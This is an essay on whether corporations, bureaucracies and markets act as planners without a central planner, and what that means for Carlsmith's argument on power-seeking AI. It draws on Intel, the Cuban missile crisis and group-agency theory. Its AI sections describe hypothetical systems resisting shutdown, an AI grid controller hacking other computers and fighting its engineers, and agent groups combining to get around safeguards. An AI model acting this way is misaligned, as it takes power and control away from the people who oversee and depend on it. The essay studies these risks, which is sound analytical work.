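# Corporations, bureaucracies and markets as distributed planners: the analogy with superintelligent AI

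## The planning criterion and why organizations seem to challenge it

Corporations, government departments and markets produce results that no single person could. They build airliners, pay pensions to millions of people and bring bread to a city every morning, usually without anyone who understands the whole operation. For this reason, writers on artificial intelligence have compared them with superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. The comparison bears on one argument about AI risk, that the AI systems that could one day take control away from humanity are the ones that make plans. Organizations seem to be a test of that idea because they are powerful and have existed for a long time, yet it is often hard to say who inside them, if anyone, is doing the planning.

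*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the leading formulations of the argument. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He worries about AI systems that have three properties at once.

### Three properties

The first is advanced capability. A system has it if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. It doesn't have to be skilled at everything. A negotiator that no human could outdo would be one example. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division but doesn't count, because long division no longer brings much power.

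Agentic planning is the property that matters most here. A system has it if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. In Carlsmith's everyday example, someone who wants to get to New York buys a flight, checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. She has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and she picks actions because their outcomes score well by her own standards. A thermostat keeps a house at a steady temperature without doing this, and a forest fire spreads reliably with no model of the world. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does qualify. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify on that ground alone, because it must also use the plan to choose its own actions.

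Carlsmith deliberately keeps the definition loose. The process inside the system need only be close enough to planning that an observer can predict the system's behavior by treating it as a planner. He does not require that the system maximize a mathematical score, that its objectives be simple or long-term, or that its parts be planners themselves.

Finally, strategic awareness requires the system's models to be good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world. An office worker has it if she sees that whoever controls the budget can get most other things done, and applies for jobs accordingly. An AI system would have it if it could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and if it used the answers in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness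 because its models cover only the game of Go.

Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". In 2021 he thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. In a later essay he writes that AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation that dangerous power-seeking requires.

The argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070, (1) people will be able to build APS systems at a bearable cost, and (2) they will have strong reasons to build and use them. (3) APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. (4) Some deployed systems will then seek power with serious effects, such as more than a trillion dollars of total damage. (5) Some of this power-seeking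 will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, and called the figure highly unstable. He raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

### Why planning carries the weight

The planning criterion is the claim that agentic planning sets apart the AI systems that could disempower humanity. It first appears in premise (1), as part of a definition, but it matters most in premises (3) and (4), where Carlsmith has to explain why a system with faulty objectives would seek power.

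Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps a wide range of agents reach a wide range of objectives in a given environment, such as money, territory, information or authority. He also suggests thinking of it as the number of options open to an agent. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Carlsmith takes his list of such means from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro: survival, protection of one's present goals from change, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

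Carlsmith gives an example of an ordinary malfunction. An AI system that runs an electrical grid is supposed to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the harm stays within the power the system already had, and engineers can fix the fault once they notice it. If the system plans and is strategically aware, however, it may break into other computers to improve its calculations, or resist when the engineers try to take the grid away from it. The harm can then extend beyond the system's original role and become harder to correct because the system is working against the engineers.

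Some things fall between the melted-down plant and the scheming grid controller. Carlsmith mentions pathogens and computer viruses, which spread and survive attempts to remove them. He sets them aside because they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence, which is reasonable for his purposes. But they show that resistance to correction does not always come from a plan, and some organizations may resist it without planning to.

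Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment that has some of the same ambiguity. OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders even locked a ramp away before the seekers could reach it. The resources were useful, so training produced agents that took them. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning these agents did.

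Philosophers disagree about how far instrumental convergence extends. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will in fact pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith's report partly answers this by pointing out that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Carlsmith thinks people hold back largely because power is hard to get, though also because of their scruples, and that a very capable system might get it easily. This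 seems right about opportunity, but it leaves Thorstad's point about scruples largely unanswered, since picking up a check wrongs nobody.

The formal results are also mixed. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) considers an agent with randomly drawn final goals that always chooses whatever best serves them in expectation. He finds some truth in the claim that such an agent will tend toward power, but he also proves that no suitable measure of power can rank every pair of options. For instance, whether a medical degree or a law degree gives a person more power depends on what she wants to do. So without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't predict anything from instrumental convergence, though we can predict more when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires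 and finds that rational agents lean toward certain choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their present desires.

Carlsmith has since conceded that he left the idea too vague. In the later essay he argues that the whole balance of an agent's options has to favor seeking power, so having some incentive to seek it isn't enough. He describes an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of succeeding, which would bring her about ten million dollars and a life on the run. Whether the theft makes sense for her depends on how much she wants the money, how content she is in her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Planning still matters to the argument, but a strategically aware planner may have no overall reason to seize power, and this is as true of a company or a ministry as of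 a machine.

### Corporations, bureaucracies and markets

The word "organization" only loosely describes the things that seem to challenge the criterion, and a market is not strictly an organization. The three main kinds (corporations, bureaucracies and markets) differ in where one would look for a plan.

A corporation is a body that the law treats as a person separate from its members, so that it can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Shareholders own it and usually elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers and answers for the largest decisions. The board is therefore an obvious place to start finding out what the corporation is doing or planning.

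A bureaucracy, such as a tax authority, assigns work to offices, each with fixed duties and a place in a hierarchy. Officeholders decide cases by written rules, so when one retires, the next applies the same rules to the same kinds of file. Nobody owns a public bureaucracy, and its purposes are usually set from outside by a legislature or a ruler. If there is a plan, much of it may be contained in rules whose authors left long ago.

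No one is in charge of a market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) defines markets as institutions in which individuals or collective agents exchange goods and services, usually for money, which leads prices to form. Governments may regulate a market, but no board decides how much bread a city will eat. Bakers, millers and shoppers each decide for themselves what to make, sell and buy.

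Real cases mix these forms. A large corporation contains a bureaucracy and trades in markets, so who seems to do the planning may depend on which part an observer looks at.

### The challenge

The case against the planning criterion comes down to three claims.

1. Organizations achieve what planners achieve.
2. Sometimes no part of an organization does the planning.
3. A test that looks for a planner may therefore pass over something dangerous.

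There is little to dispute in claim 1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the example of a modern research institution, which can solve problems that no single polymath could, and suggests that many AI agents might reach superintelligence in the same way. Economists go further and model the firm as a rational agent that maximizes profit, and *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) cites this practice to support treating corporations and AI systems as similar cases. But this support for claim 1 creates a problem for the rest of the challenge, because if the firm really is an agent, then there is a planner, the firm itself.

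Claim 2 needs careful handling for the same reason. The bakers and millers all plan, but no one plans the city's bread supply as a whole. So the claim is about who holds the overall course of action, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about the answer. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports that some critics accept that a collective can have the summed agency of its members but deny that it ever has a further agency of its own. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly argues that corporations' decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders. Even if that is right, claim 2 could still be true, because a decision can trace back to four hundred people without any one of them having made it.

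The practical worry comes from claim 3. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone. For example, a group of agents might combine individually harmless abilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. An inspector who examined each system separately would miss the danger. How much this weakens the planning criterion depends on whether the inspector is supposed to examine the individual systems or the whole group. Carlsmith says that unclear thinking about agency and related ideas is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

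Whether organizations challenge the planning criterion depends partly on how strong the criterion is. If it means that only planners could disempower humanity, a counterexample would have to gather power and resist correction even though neither its parts nor the whole can be said to plan. A corporation with a five-year strategy is not a counterexample to this claim, because it plans. But the same corporation is a possible counterexample if the criterion means that capable planners are generally dangerous, since corporations have planned for a long time and humanity is still in charge of its affairs. People who cite organizations against the argument from planning do not always make clear which objection they mean, and the two require different evidence.

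### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion comes from treating several questions as one. An organization plans if it, or something within it, selects a course of action for its expected results. Whether it seeks power is a separate question. A village choir may plan its concert season in detail without seeking power. A firm may also grow very large without anyone aiming at dominance, because its habits happened to suit the times while its rivals failed.

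Findings about corporations and markets may not carry over to AI. Large corporations, even if they both plan and seek power, consist of people, who sleep, quarrel, resign, mostly obey the law and talk to journalists. If corporations have stayed within bounds, the reason may be those people and the courts and competitors around them. An AI system might have no such parts and face weaker checks. The inference from harmful markets to harmful AI can also fail. A market that causes harm nobody planned shows that unplanned harm is possible, but we would need a further argument to show that a collection of AI systems would behave like that market.

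## What it means for a plan to have no planner

People who say that an organization follows a plan nobody made may be describing any of four very different situations, only some of which cause problems for the planning criterion.

1. Single planner. One part works out the course of action and the others execute it. A general picks a convoy's route, and the drivers follow it.
2. Shared design. Several parts each plan a piece under a common design that they all know. The engineers who design an airliner's wing may understand little about its landing gear, but both teams work to one specification, and anyone on the project can look up what the aircraft is meant to be.
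3. Distributed planning. The parts together select a course of action for its results, although no part represents the whole course. Imagine a relief agency with five depots and no head office. Each depot forecasts the needs of its own district, tells its neighbors what it expects to want or to spare, and revises its shipments as their messages arrive. When the revisions stop, the shipments suit the forecasts for the whole country, but no depot has a list of them.
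4. Unplanned order. Selection or local rules yield a result that looks planned, and nothing represents it at any level. People who cross a field to a railway station each take the shortest dry way, and trampled grass attracts the next walker. After a year there is a path roughly where a surveyor would have put one.

A part "represents" a course of action, in this sense, if it contains something that both describes and guides what the whole will do. A memo, a marked chart or a person's belief could qualify.

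The relief agency as a whole meets Carlsmith's loose standard for agentic planning, even though no depot holds the plan, but the path does not meet it. So of the four cases, only unplanned order could refute the claim that only planners could disempower humanity.

### A test for foresight

Distributed planning and unplanned order can look the same from the outside, because both produce a sensible arrangement without a master plan that anyone could find. But only distributed planning should respond to news of a future change before the change happens. The depots start shipping food to a district now if forecasters expect a flood there next month. People walking to the station, however, go on trampling the same path until the last train has left, even if the railway announced a month earlier that the station would close.

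One test of whether a system plans is whether the whole changes course when it gets new information about the future, or only after losses. Planning means choosing actions for their expected results, so a change in what the parts expect should change what the whole does before any results come in. Selection works only from past results. A local rule may respond to present conditions, but it won't respond to a consequence that hasn't yet affected what the rule measures.

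A response to news is evidence of planning only if the news is of a kind that past losses could not have prepared the system for. Many trees drop their leaves as the days shorten, weeks before the first hard frost, but they do not predict the frost. They descend from trees that survived many winters, and they respond to a cue that used to precede frost. A single failure to react proves little, because a planner may hear the news and disbelieve it, or decide that changing course is not worth it.

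The test also doesn't show where the planning happens. A ministry with one very good forecaster at the top would move early too, so telling a single planner from distributed planning still requires looking at how the organization works internally.

### How a navigation team fixes a ship's position

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) gives a well-known description of a group doing a calculation that no member does alone. Hutchins, an anthropologist, studied how US Navy navigation teams work out their ship's position when it is close to land. The teams repeat the following cycle, usually about every three minutes.

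1. The plotter, who works at the chart table, picks three landmarks that appear on the chart and should be in view. The recorder, beside him, passes their names by phone to two sailors posted on either side of the ship.
2. On a signal, the two sailors aim a sighting device called an alidade at the landmarks. It shows them the compass direction of each landmark in degrees.
3. They report the numbers by phone. The recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
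4. The plotter sets a one-armed protractor, which sailors call a hoey, to the first number and draws a line on the chart through the first landmark. The ship must be somewhere on that line. A second line crosses it at the ship's position. The third is a check: if the three lines form a large triangle instead of nearly meeting at a point, somebody has made a mistake.
5. From the ship's course and speed, the plotter marks where the ship ought to be at the next fix. He uses this to pick the next landmarks.

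As many as ten people may help track a ship's position, direction and speed. The sailor sighting landmarks through the alidade doesn't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmarks. Hutchins argues that the team is itself a cognitive system whose properties differ from those of its members.

He seems right about the calculation. But the navigation team is a weaker example of a plan without a planner than it first appears. The finished position is a pencil mark on a chart that anyone at the table can read. The Navy trained the sailors in a standard procedure, so they work from a shared design, and the officers who use the fixes decide where the ship should go. The team passes the foresight test because one man, the plotter, marks the ship's projected position on the chart, which can show that the ship is heading for shallow water while there is still time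 to turn.

The same kind of team came closer to unplanned order when it lost its gyrocompass on the way into San Diego harbor. The sailors could now measure a landmark's direction only relative to the ship's bow. For every line on the chart, somebody had to add four numbers: the relative direction, the heading on the magnetic compass, a correction for the ship's own magnetism, and a correction for the gap between magnetic north and true north. The plotter and the recorder at first did these sums in no fixed order. After many tries, they settled into a steady and efficient division of the work that neither had proposed, as each adjusted to the half-finished sums the other handed him. Hutchins regards the result as an undesigned solution of the kind one would hope for from a designer.

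### A government as a loose alliance

Observers of governments often make the opposite mistake of seeing one planner where there may be several organizations, each following its own routine. Allison (1969) made this argument in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, about the thirteen days in October 1962 when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. He explained the American naval blockade of the island in three different ways.

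Model I, the rational policy model, treats a government as one actor that chooses the best means to its ends. Two RAND Corporation analysts reasoned this way about the Soviet government. Defending Cuba would have taken fewer missiles, and only medium-range ones, so they concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to overcome the American lead in strategic weapons. Model III, the bureaucratic politics model, explains what a government does as the outcome of bargaining among officials who want different things.

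Model II, the organizational process model, bears most directly on planning. It treats what looks like a government's choice as the output of large organizations working in their usual ways. A president can start and combine existing routines but cannot easily get new ones in a week. Allison asks the reader to picture someone watching chess moves on a screen. She would assume that one player was trying to win, but after several games she might suspect a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by standard procedure. An unfamiliar trap would help her find out. A single good player would see it forming and avoid it, whereas an alliance running on fixed routines would tend to fall into it and revise the routines later, if at all.

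Allison's account of how Washington discovered the missiles in Cuba is an example of this. On October 4, American intelligence officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that photographed the missiles did not take place until October 14. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force had spent part of the time in between arguing over which of them should fly it. It is hard to believe that anyone wanted a ten-day delay. It happened because each organization was defending its own jurisdiction.

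Still, the missile crisis is poor evidence that governments act without planners. President Kennedy and a small group of advisers compared several courses of action and chose the blockade before anyone had fired a missile. They had a plan, even if the organizations carrying it out were slow and partly departed from it. Allison himself says that a crisis decision by a few people under extreme threat is the ideal case for the rational model. He also presents his three accounts more as a way to generate hypotheses than to test them.

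Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of Allison's three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis. Model II is also difficult to use against the planning criterion, because an organization can look ahead by following a routine. A weather office issues storm warnings by standard procedure, for example, and as a result ships stay in port before the storm arrives. Finding that an organization runs on routines therefore doesn't settle whether it plans.

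### Strategies that nobody intended

Businesses also do things consistently for years without anyone having meant them to. The usual terms for this come from the management scholars Mintzberg and Waters (1985), who treat a strategy as a pattern in what an organization does, whatever its leaders have announced. They call a strategy deliberate if the organization does what its leaders intended, and emergent if nobody intended the pattern beforehand.

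The pure forms are rare. A perfectly deliberate strategy would need detailed intentions that practically everyone in the organization shared, and nothing outside could interfere with them. A perfectly emergent one would need consistent action with no intention behind it at all. Mintzberg and Waters place eight types of real strategy along the range between these extremes:

| Type | Where the pattern comes from |
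|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders state precise intentions and enforce them with budgets and controls |
| Entrepreneurial | One person in charge pursues a vision of her own |
| Ideological | Members share a vision and hold one another to it |
| Umbrella | Leaders set limits or broad targets, and others act within them |
| Process | Leaders control the procedures and leave the content to others |
| Unconnected | One unit goes its own way |
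| Consensus | Members converge by adjusting to one another |
| Imposed | Outside pressure leaves little choice |

These types describe where intentions come from, not whether there was foresight. Suppose a university shifts from the humanities to the sciences over twenty years, though no president or committee ever proposed it. The strategy is emergent, but it could have come about with or without foresight. The departments may have hired according to forecasts of student demand and kept one another informed, which would be distributed planning. Or the departments that happened to suit the students may have grown while the others shrank, which would be unplanned order.

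An emergent strategy can also become deliberate if leaders notice the pattern and adopt it. This is roughly what happened in the case management scholars cite most often.

### Intel's exit from memory chips

The American chip maker Intel made its name with the dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chip, which it introduced in 1970. Computers use DRAM as working memory. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, puts Intel's share of the DRAM market at more than 80 percent in the 1970s and at 2 or 3 percent by 1984. Japanese firms had learned to make the chips better and more cheaply. Intel had also moved most of its factory capacity to other products, although its top managers had never decided to leave the memory business.

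*Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* (Burgelman, 1991) uses a field study of Intel to explain how this could happen. Burgelman treats a firm as a small ecology in which projects compete for money, people and factory space. Some projects fit the official strategy and others begin outside it, as Intel's microprocessors did. Selection therefore happens within firms as well as among them.

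At Intel, selection happened largely through a rule for allocating factory capacity. A chip factory makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. When capacity ran short, Intel gave it to the product with the highest margin per wafer, which is the number of working chips on the wafer multiplied by the difference between a chip's price and its cost. In an invented example, a wafer of 200 working memory chips with a margin of $1 each yields $200, and a wafer of 100 working processors with a margin of $10 each yields $1,000, so the next free wafer goes to processors. People can apply this rule without having an opinion about the future of memory chips.

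The rule came into play repeatedly, as demand for chips surged in 1980, 1983 and the first half of 1984. Japanese competition was pushing DRAM prices down, so DRAMs lost capacity each time. Burgelman argues in his 1994 article *Fading Memories* that middle managers in effect took Intel out of the DRAM market in 1983 and 1984 by giving the capacity to microprocessors, and that the two top executives, Gordon Moore and Andrew Grove, endorsed the result afterward.

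Intel's leaders still thought of it as a memory firm. Grove recalls in his memoir, in a passage that the business site Commoncog reproduces, that even after ten years in the business "Intel still stood for memories". The teaching case *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) describes a company that still believed DRAMs were important to its technology. The research budget reflected that belief. According to the consulting firm Innosight, memory still received a third of Intel's research spending when it had fallen to 4 percent of sales.

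The foresight test applies fairly directly here, because Intel had early warning. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996) describes several years of debate inside the company and traces the first warnings to managers returning from Japan. Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, a history of Intel's factories, adds that the American who ran Intel's Tokyo office kept reporting that Japanese production lines had far fewer defective chips. "Nobody believed him, including me," the head of component production later said. Intel could have used the reports to predict where DRAM margins were heading, but its rule for allocating capacity was based only on current margins, so capacity moved after those margins had fallen.

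By this standard, the shift away from DRAMs was unplanned order. It may look more farsighted than it was because we know how well microprocessors later did. In the early 1980s, Intel's most profitable products were EPROMs, chips that keep their contents when the power is off, so a rule based on margins would have favored them too. The rule provided no way to predict that, starting in the fall of 1984, Japanese firms would cut EPROM prices by 90 percent in nine months. Lécuyer reports that Intel's most advanced EPROM went from $30 to about $3, well below what it cost to make.

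A firm with many products can seem to anticipate trouble because some part of it gets into trouble first. Intel's early losses fell on one product line, and the rule responded to those. The company as a whole was profitable until the second half of 1985, and by then it had largely stopped making DRAMs, so someone who looked only at its accounts might conclude that it had acted in advance.

### Whether the executives planned it after all

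A natural objection is that somebody at Intel made the rule that factory space should go to the most profitable chips, presumably to keep the company healthy as markets changed. On this view, whoever made the rule was the planner, and the middle managers only carried out the plan.

Lécuyer's history gives the objection some support, since it shows that Intel's top executives were more involved than the usual account suggests. In the fall of 1983, when Intel could not fill its orders, the two men in charge of its factories chose, with Moore and Grove's backing, to reserve capacity for the most advanced and profitable chips and to have Japanese firms make the oldest ones. Moore and Grove also decided in November 1984 not to put a newly developed DRAM into production, and about a year later they announced that Intel would stop supplying DRAMs altogether.

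But the executives could support the policy without planning its result. A householder who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees doesn't plan each firing of the furnace, but she would approve of each one because it gives her what she wanted. Intel's executives wanted high margins and also wanted to lead the world in memory. Their rule served the first aim but worked against the second. Had they known in 1980 that it would take Intel out of DRAMs, they would probably have objected or changed the rule. Their continued spending on memory research is better evidence of this than anything they said later, since people planning to leave a business would be unlikely to spend a third of their research budget on it.

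In Mintzberg and Waters's terms, this was a process strategy, in which the leaders controlled the procedure and left the content to others. The leaders are responsible for the outcome in one sense, because they could have inspected the rule's effects and overruled it. Innosight draws the practical lesson that senior managers should pay less attention to formal strategy and more to how the company allocates resources. But people can be responsible for a result they did not plan. Designing a rule does not make someone the planner of everything that follows from it, just as legislators who write a tax code do not plan every scheme that accountants later find in it.

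The objection does establish that the rule's good sense came partly from people, who had judged that margins were a reasonable guide to what Intel should make and were watching closely enough to step in. This makes Intel a less pure example of a plan without a planner than a practice that spreads only because the firms without it go bankrupt. Intel was also under outside pressure. Most American chip makers left the DRAM market in 1985, so Intel would probably have had to leave even with a different rule.

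The last steps did require a planner. Moore and Grove turned down the new chip before Intel had sold any, because of what they expected to happen if Intel tried. The capacity rule did not apply to the research budget and could not be used to close a product line that customers still relied on. Even then the executives hesitated. Grove recalls in his memoir that he asked Moore in mid-1985 what a new chief executive would do in their place, and Moore said that a new chief executive would get Intel out of memories. This was months after the decision, which Lécuyer dates to November 1984.

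## When an organization has aims and judgments of its own

Intel left the memory business while its leaders still thought of it as a memory firm. Philosophers disagree about whether a company like Intel can itself want anything. Some think only the people in it can. Others think a company can be a group agent, an organization that has its own aims and judgments and acts on them consistently enough to count as an agent. If the second group is right, a company can have a plan that none of its executives would have chosen.

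### How a person's act becomes a company's act

In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French gave an influential account of when the actions of people inside a company count as the company's own. In his view, this depends on the "corporate internal decision structure", which has two parts. One is an organization chart that sets out the company's posts, with their ranks and responsibilities. The other is a set of rules for recognizing a decision as the company's. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as how many directors must vote, and others concern policy.

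Suppose a purchasing manager orders a thousand tons of steel. If the order is within her spending limit and serves the company's policy of keeping three months' stock, the company has bought the steel, whatever she thinks of the price. If she placed the order to rescue her brother's steelworks, the company may still have to pay, but French's account gives us grounds to call the purchase her act rather than the company's.

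Critics objected that a company's official structure often doesn't determine its decisions. Intel's stated policy, for example, favored memory chips, while a rule about profit margins shifted factory production to other products. A defender of French could answer that the margin rule was part of Intel's real decision structure. That seems fair, but it defines the structure as whatever produces the company's behavior, so we need some other way to tell an agent's decision from the mere outcome of a process.

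### Three conditions for agency

The philosopher List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, offers a test that builds on his earlier book with Philip Pettit. An agent must have:

1. Representations: states that encode how it takes things to be.
2. Motivations: states that encode how it would like things to be.
3. A capacity to act: it can pursue its goals in line with its representations.

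In List's example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes there. His belief is a representation, his desire is a motivation, and he acts on both. In a company, a sales forecast adopted by the board could serve as a representation and a profit target as a motivation, provided the staff change what they make when the forecast changes. A market lacks this kind of agency if it has no single ranking of outcomes to serve as its motivation.

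These conditions are weaker than those for Carlsmith's agentic planning. A dog that smells food in its bowl, wants to eat and walks over to it meets all three, perhaps without comparing one course of action with another. So showing that a company is a group agent does not show that it plans. We also need signs that it chooses among options by their expected results. Many companies' budgets and investment proposals contain such signs.

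List defends the view that a company literally has aims and judgments by pointing to the practice of social scientists. Scholars of international relations treat states as rational actors, much as economists treat firms. If we can't explain an organization's behavior without treating it as an agent, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, just as the success of physics gives us a reason to believe in gravity. The argument applies only to organized groups. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, and neither are villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, because each still acts as an individual. An organization whose members disagree can still be a group agent if we need to treat the whole as one to explain what it does.

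The weak point in List's argument is the claim that we can't explain organizations' behavior without treating them as agents. Only one of Allison's three models treated the government as a single actor, while the other two relied on routines and bargaining. Where those explain an organization's behavior just as well, List's argument gives little support to the idea that the organization is an agent. He also insists that being predictable as an agent is only evidence of agency, which is stricter than Carlsmith's loose standard for planning.

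### Three directors and a rival

A puzzle about voting shows why we can't simply treat a company's judgments as those of most of its members. If we could, we could do without the idea of group agents fairly easily, and "the company expects a rival" would just mean "most of the directors expect a rival".

Three directors, A, B and C, must decide whether their company should expand. They agree that it should if and only if two claims are true: a rival will enter the market, and a rival's entry would require expansion. A accepts both claims, B accepts only the first, and C accepts only the second.

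| | A rival will enter | Entry would require expansion | The company should expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the directors has reasoned badly. But if the board decides each question by majority vote, it will conclude that a rival is coming, that a rival would require the company to expand, and that the company should not expand.

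The board could avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether to expand, in which case the proposal loses two to one. Or it could vote only on the two claims and base its decision on the results, which commits the company to expanding even though two of its three directors oppose it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the first method conclusion-driven and the second premise-driven. They describe the same pattern in a court of three judges who must find both that a valid contract existed and that the defendant breached it before they can hold the defendant liable. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that wants its decisions to fit its reasons.

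The votes can take place on different days. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party decides in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defense spending. When it votes in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere, its earlier decisions limit how it can consistently vote. This may well happen in companies more often than the same-day votes in the directors' example, since a company might adopt a sales forecast in spring and a study of its factories in summer, then have to choose a course in the fall.

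### The impossibility theorem

A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit consider a group of two or more people who judge a set of connected propositions. The set includes at least two basic propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". A rule takes everyone's judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group. List and Pettit assume that each person's judgments meet three standards of rationality, and they ask whether the group's judgments can always meet them too:

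- Completeness: for every proposition, the set contains either it or its denial.
- Consistency: the set never contains both.
- Deductive closure: the set contains whatever follows logically from the rest of it.

They then place three conditions on the rule itself:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
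- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all three conditions and always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

The three directors are enough to show how the proof works. Let P be the claim that a rival will enter and Q the claim that entry would require expansion, so that "P and Q" is the case for expanding. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the rule accepts a proposition depends only on how many directors support it. P has two supporters (A and B), Q has two (A and C), and the denial of "P and Q" has two (B and C), so the rule must accept all three or reject all three.

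If the board accepts P, Q and the denial of "P and Q", it has accepted both a proposition and its denial, because P and Q together imply "P and Q". If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it has rejected the denial. But "P and Q" implies P, which the board has also rejected. Either way, the board's judgments fail one of the standards. List and Pettit extend the argument to groups of any size.

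### What each way out costs

Real groups do reach coherent decisions, so they must be giving something up. List and Pettit go through the six possibilities.

| What the group gives up | What a board could do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Discuss the matter until the directors' views line up | Discussion may fail to bring them together |
| Anonymity | Let one director, or a few, decide | The other directors' judgments may count for nothing |
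| Systematicity | Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | The board may overrule a majority on the conclusion, and directors may disagree about which claims are the premises |
| Completeness | Accept only what a very large majority supports | Many questions stay open |
| Consistency | Accept every majority view and all that follows from it | The company is committed both to expanding and to not expanding |
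| Deductive closure | Accept every majority view but not what follows from it | The company ignores what its own judgments imply |

List and Pettit regard the last two as unattractive, because such irrational judgments could hardly guide action. The other four are workable in some settings.

Discussion can solve the problem without producing full agreement, as long as the directors can then stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. A, B and C can't do this because each of them is alone on one question (A on expanding, B on whether entry would require it, C on whether the rival will enter), so whoever stands in the middle would separate two people who agree on that question. When an odd number of people can line up in this way, majority voting gives the group exactly the judgments of the person in the middle, so the company's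 view is also the view of at least one of its members.

Giving one person authority has the same effect. In a milder version, the chair decides only when the votes produce a contradiction. List and Pettit think many corporations implicitly rely on their directors in roughly this way to keep the company's commitments consistent, though shareholders can revolt if they dislike the result.

To guarantee consistency by requiring large majorities, a board must accept only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support, where *k* is the number of propositions, counting each one and its denial together. The three directors face three propositions, so each decision needs the support of more than two-thirds of them, which on a board of three means all of them. Since they don't all agree on any of the propositions, they would decide nothing. With ten propositions, the threshold would rise to more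 than nine-tenths.

Voting on premises is more practical, but somebody has to decide what the premises are. A board that felt surer of its opposition to expanding than of either claim about the rival could reason backward, keeping its opposition and dropping one of the claims, because logic doesn't determine which way it should reason.

### A plan that matches no member's view

If the directors vote on the premises, the company plans to expand because it expects a rival. Most of the board opposes the plan, but at least one director, A, agrees with both the plan and the reason for it.

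In another example from List and Pettit, a group reaches a conclusion that none of its members holds. Three workers who own their company are considering whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has two supporters, so voting on the claims separately commits the company to a sacrifice that a direct vote would have rejected unanimously.

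The company's plan now differs from every member's, but this isn't distributed planning, because someone counted the votes, drew the conclusion and recorded the whole course of action in the minutes. The depots of the imaginary relief agency had no such document. A group agent can therefore have judgments of its own that are all visible to its members.

A premise-driven procedure keeps a company's judgments separate from its members' only as long as the members accept it, and members who see where it leads can change the result. Director B, who thinks a rival is coming but opposes expansion, might notice that the votes are heading toward expansion and vote against the claim about the rival. Since C already rejects that claim, it would fail and the company would not expand. The directors could also reopen the question once they saw what they had committed themselves to.

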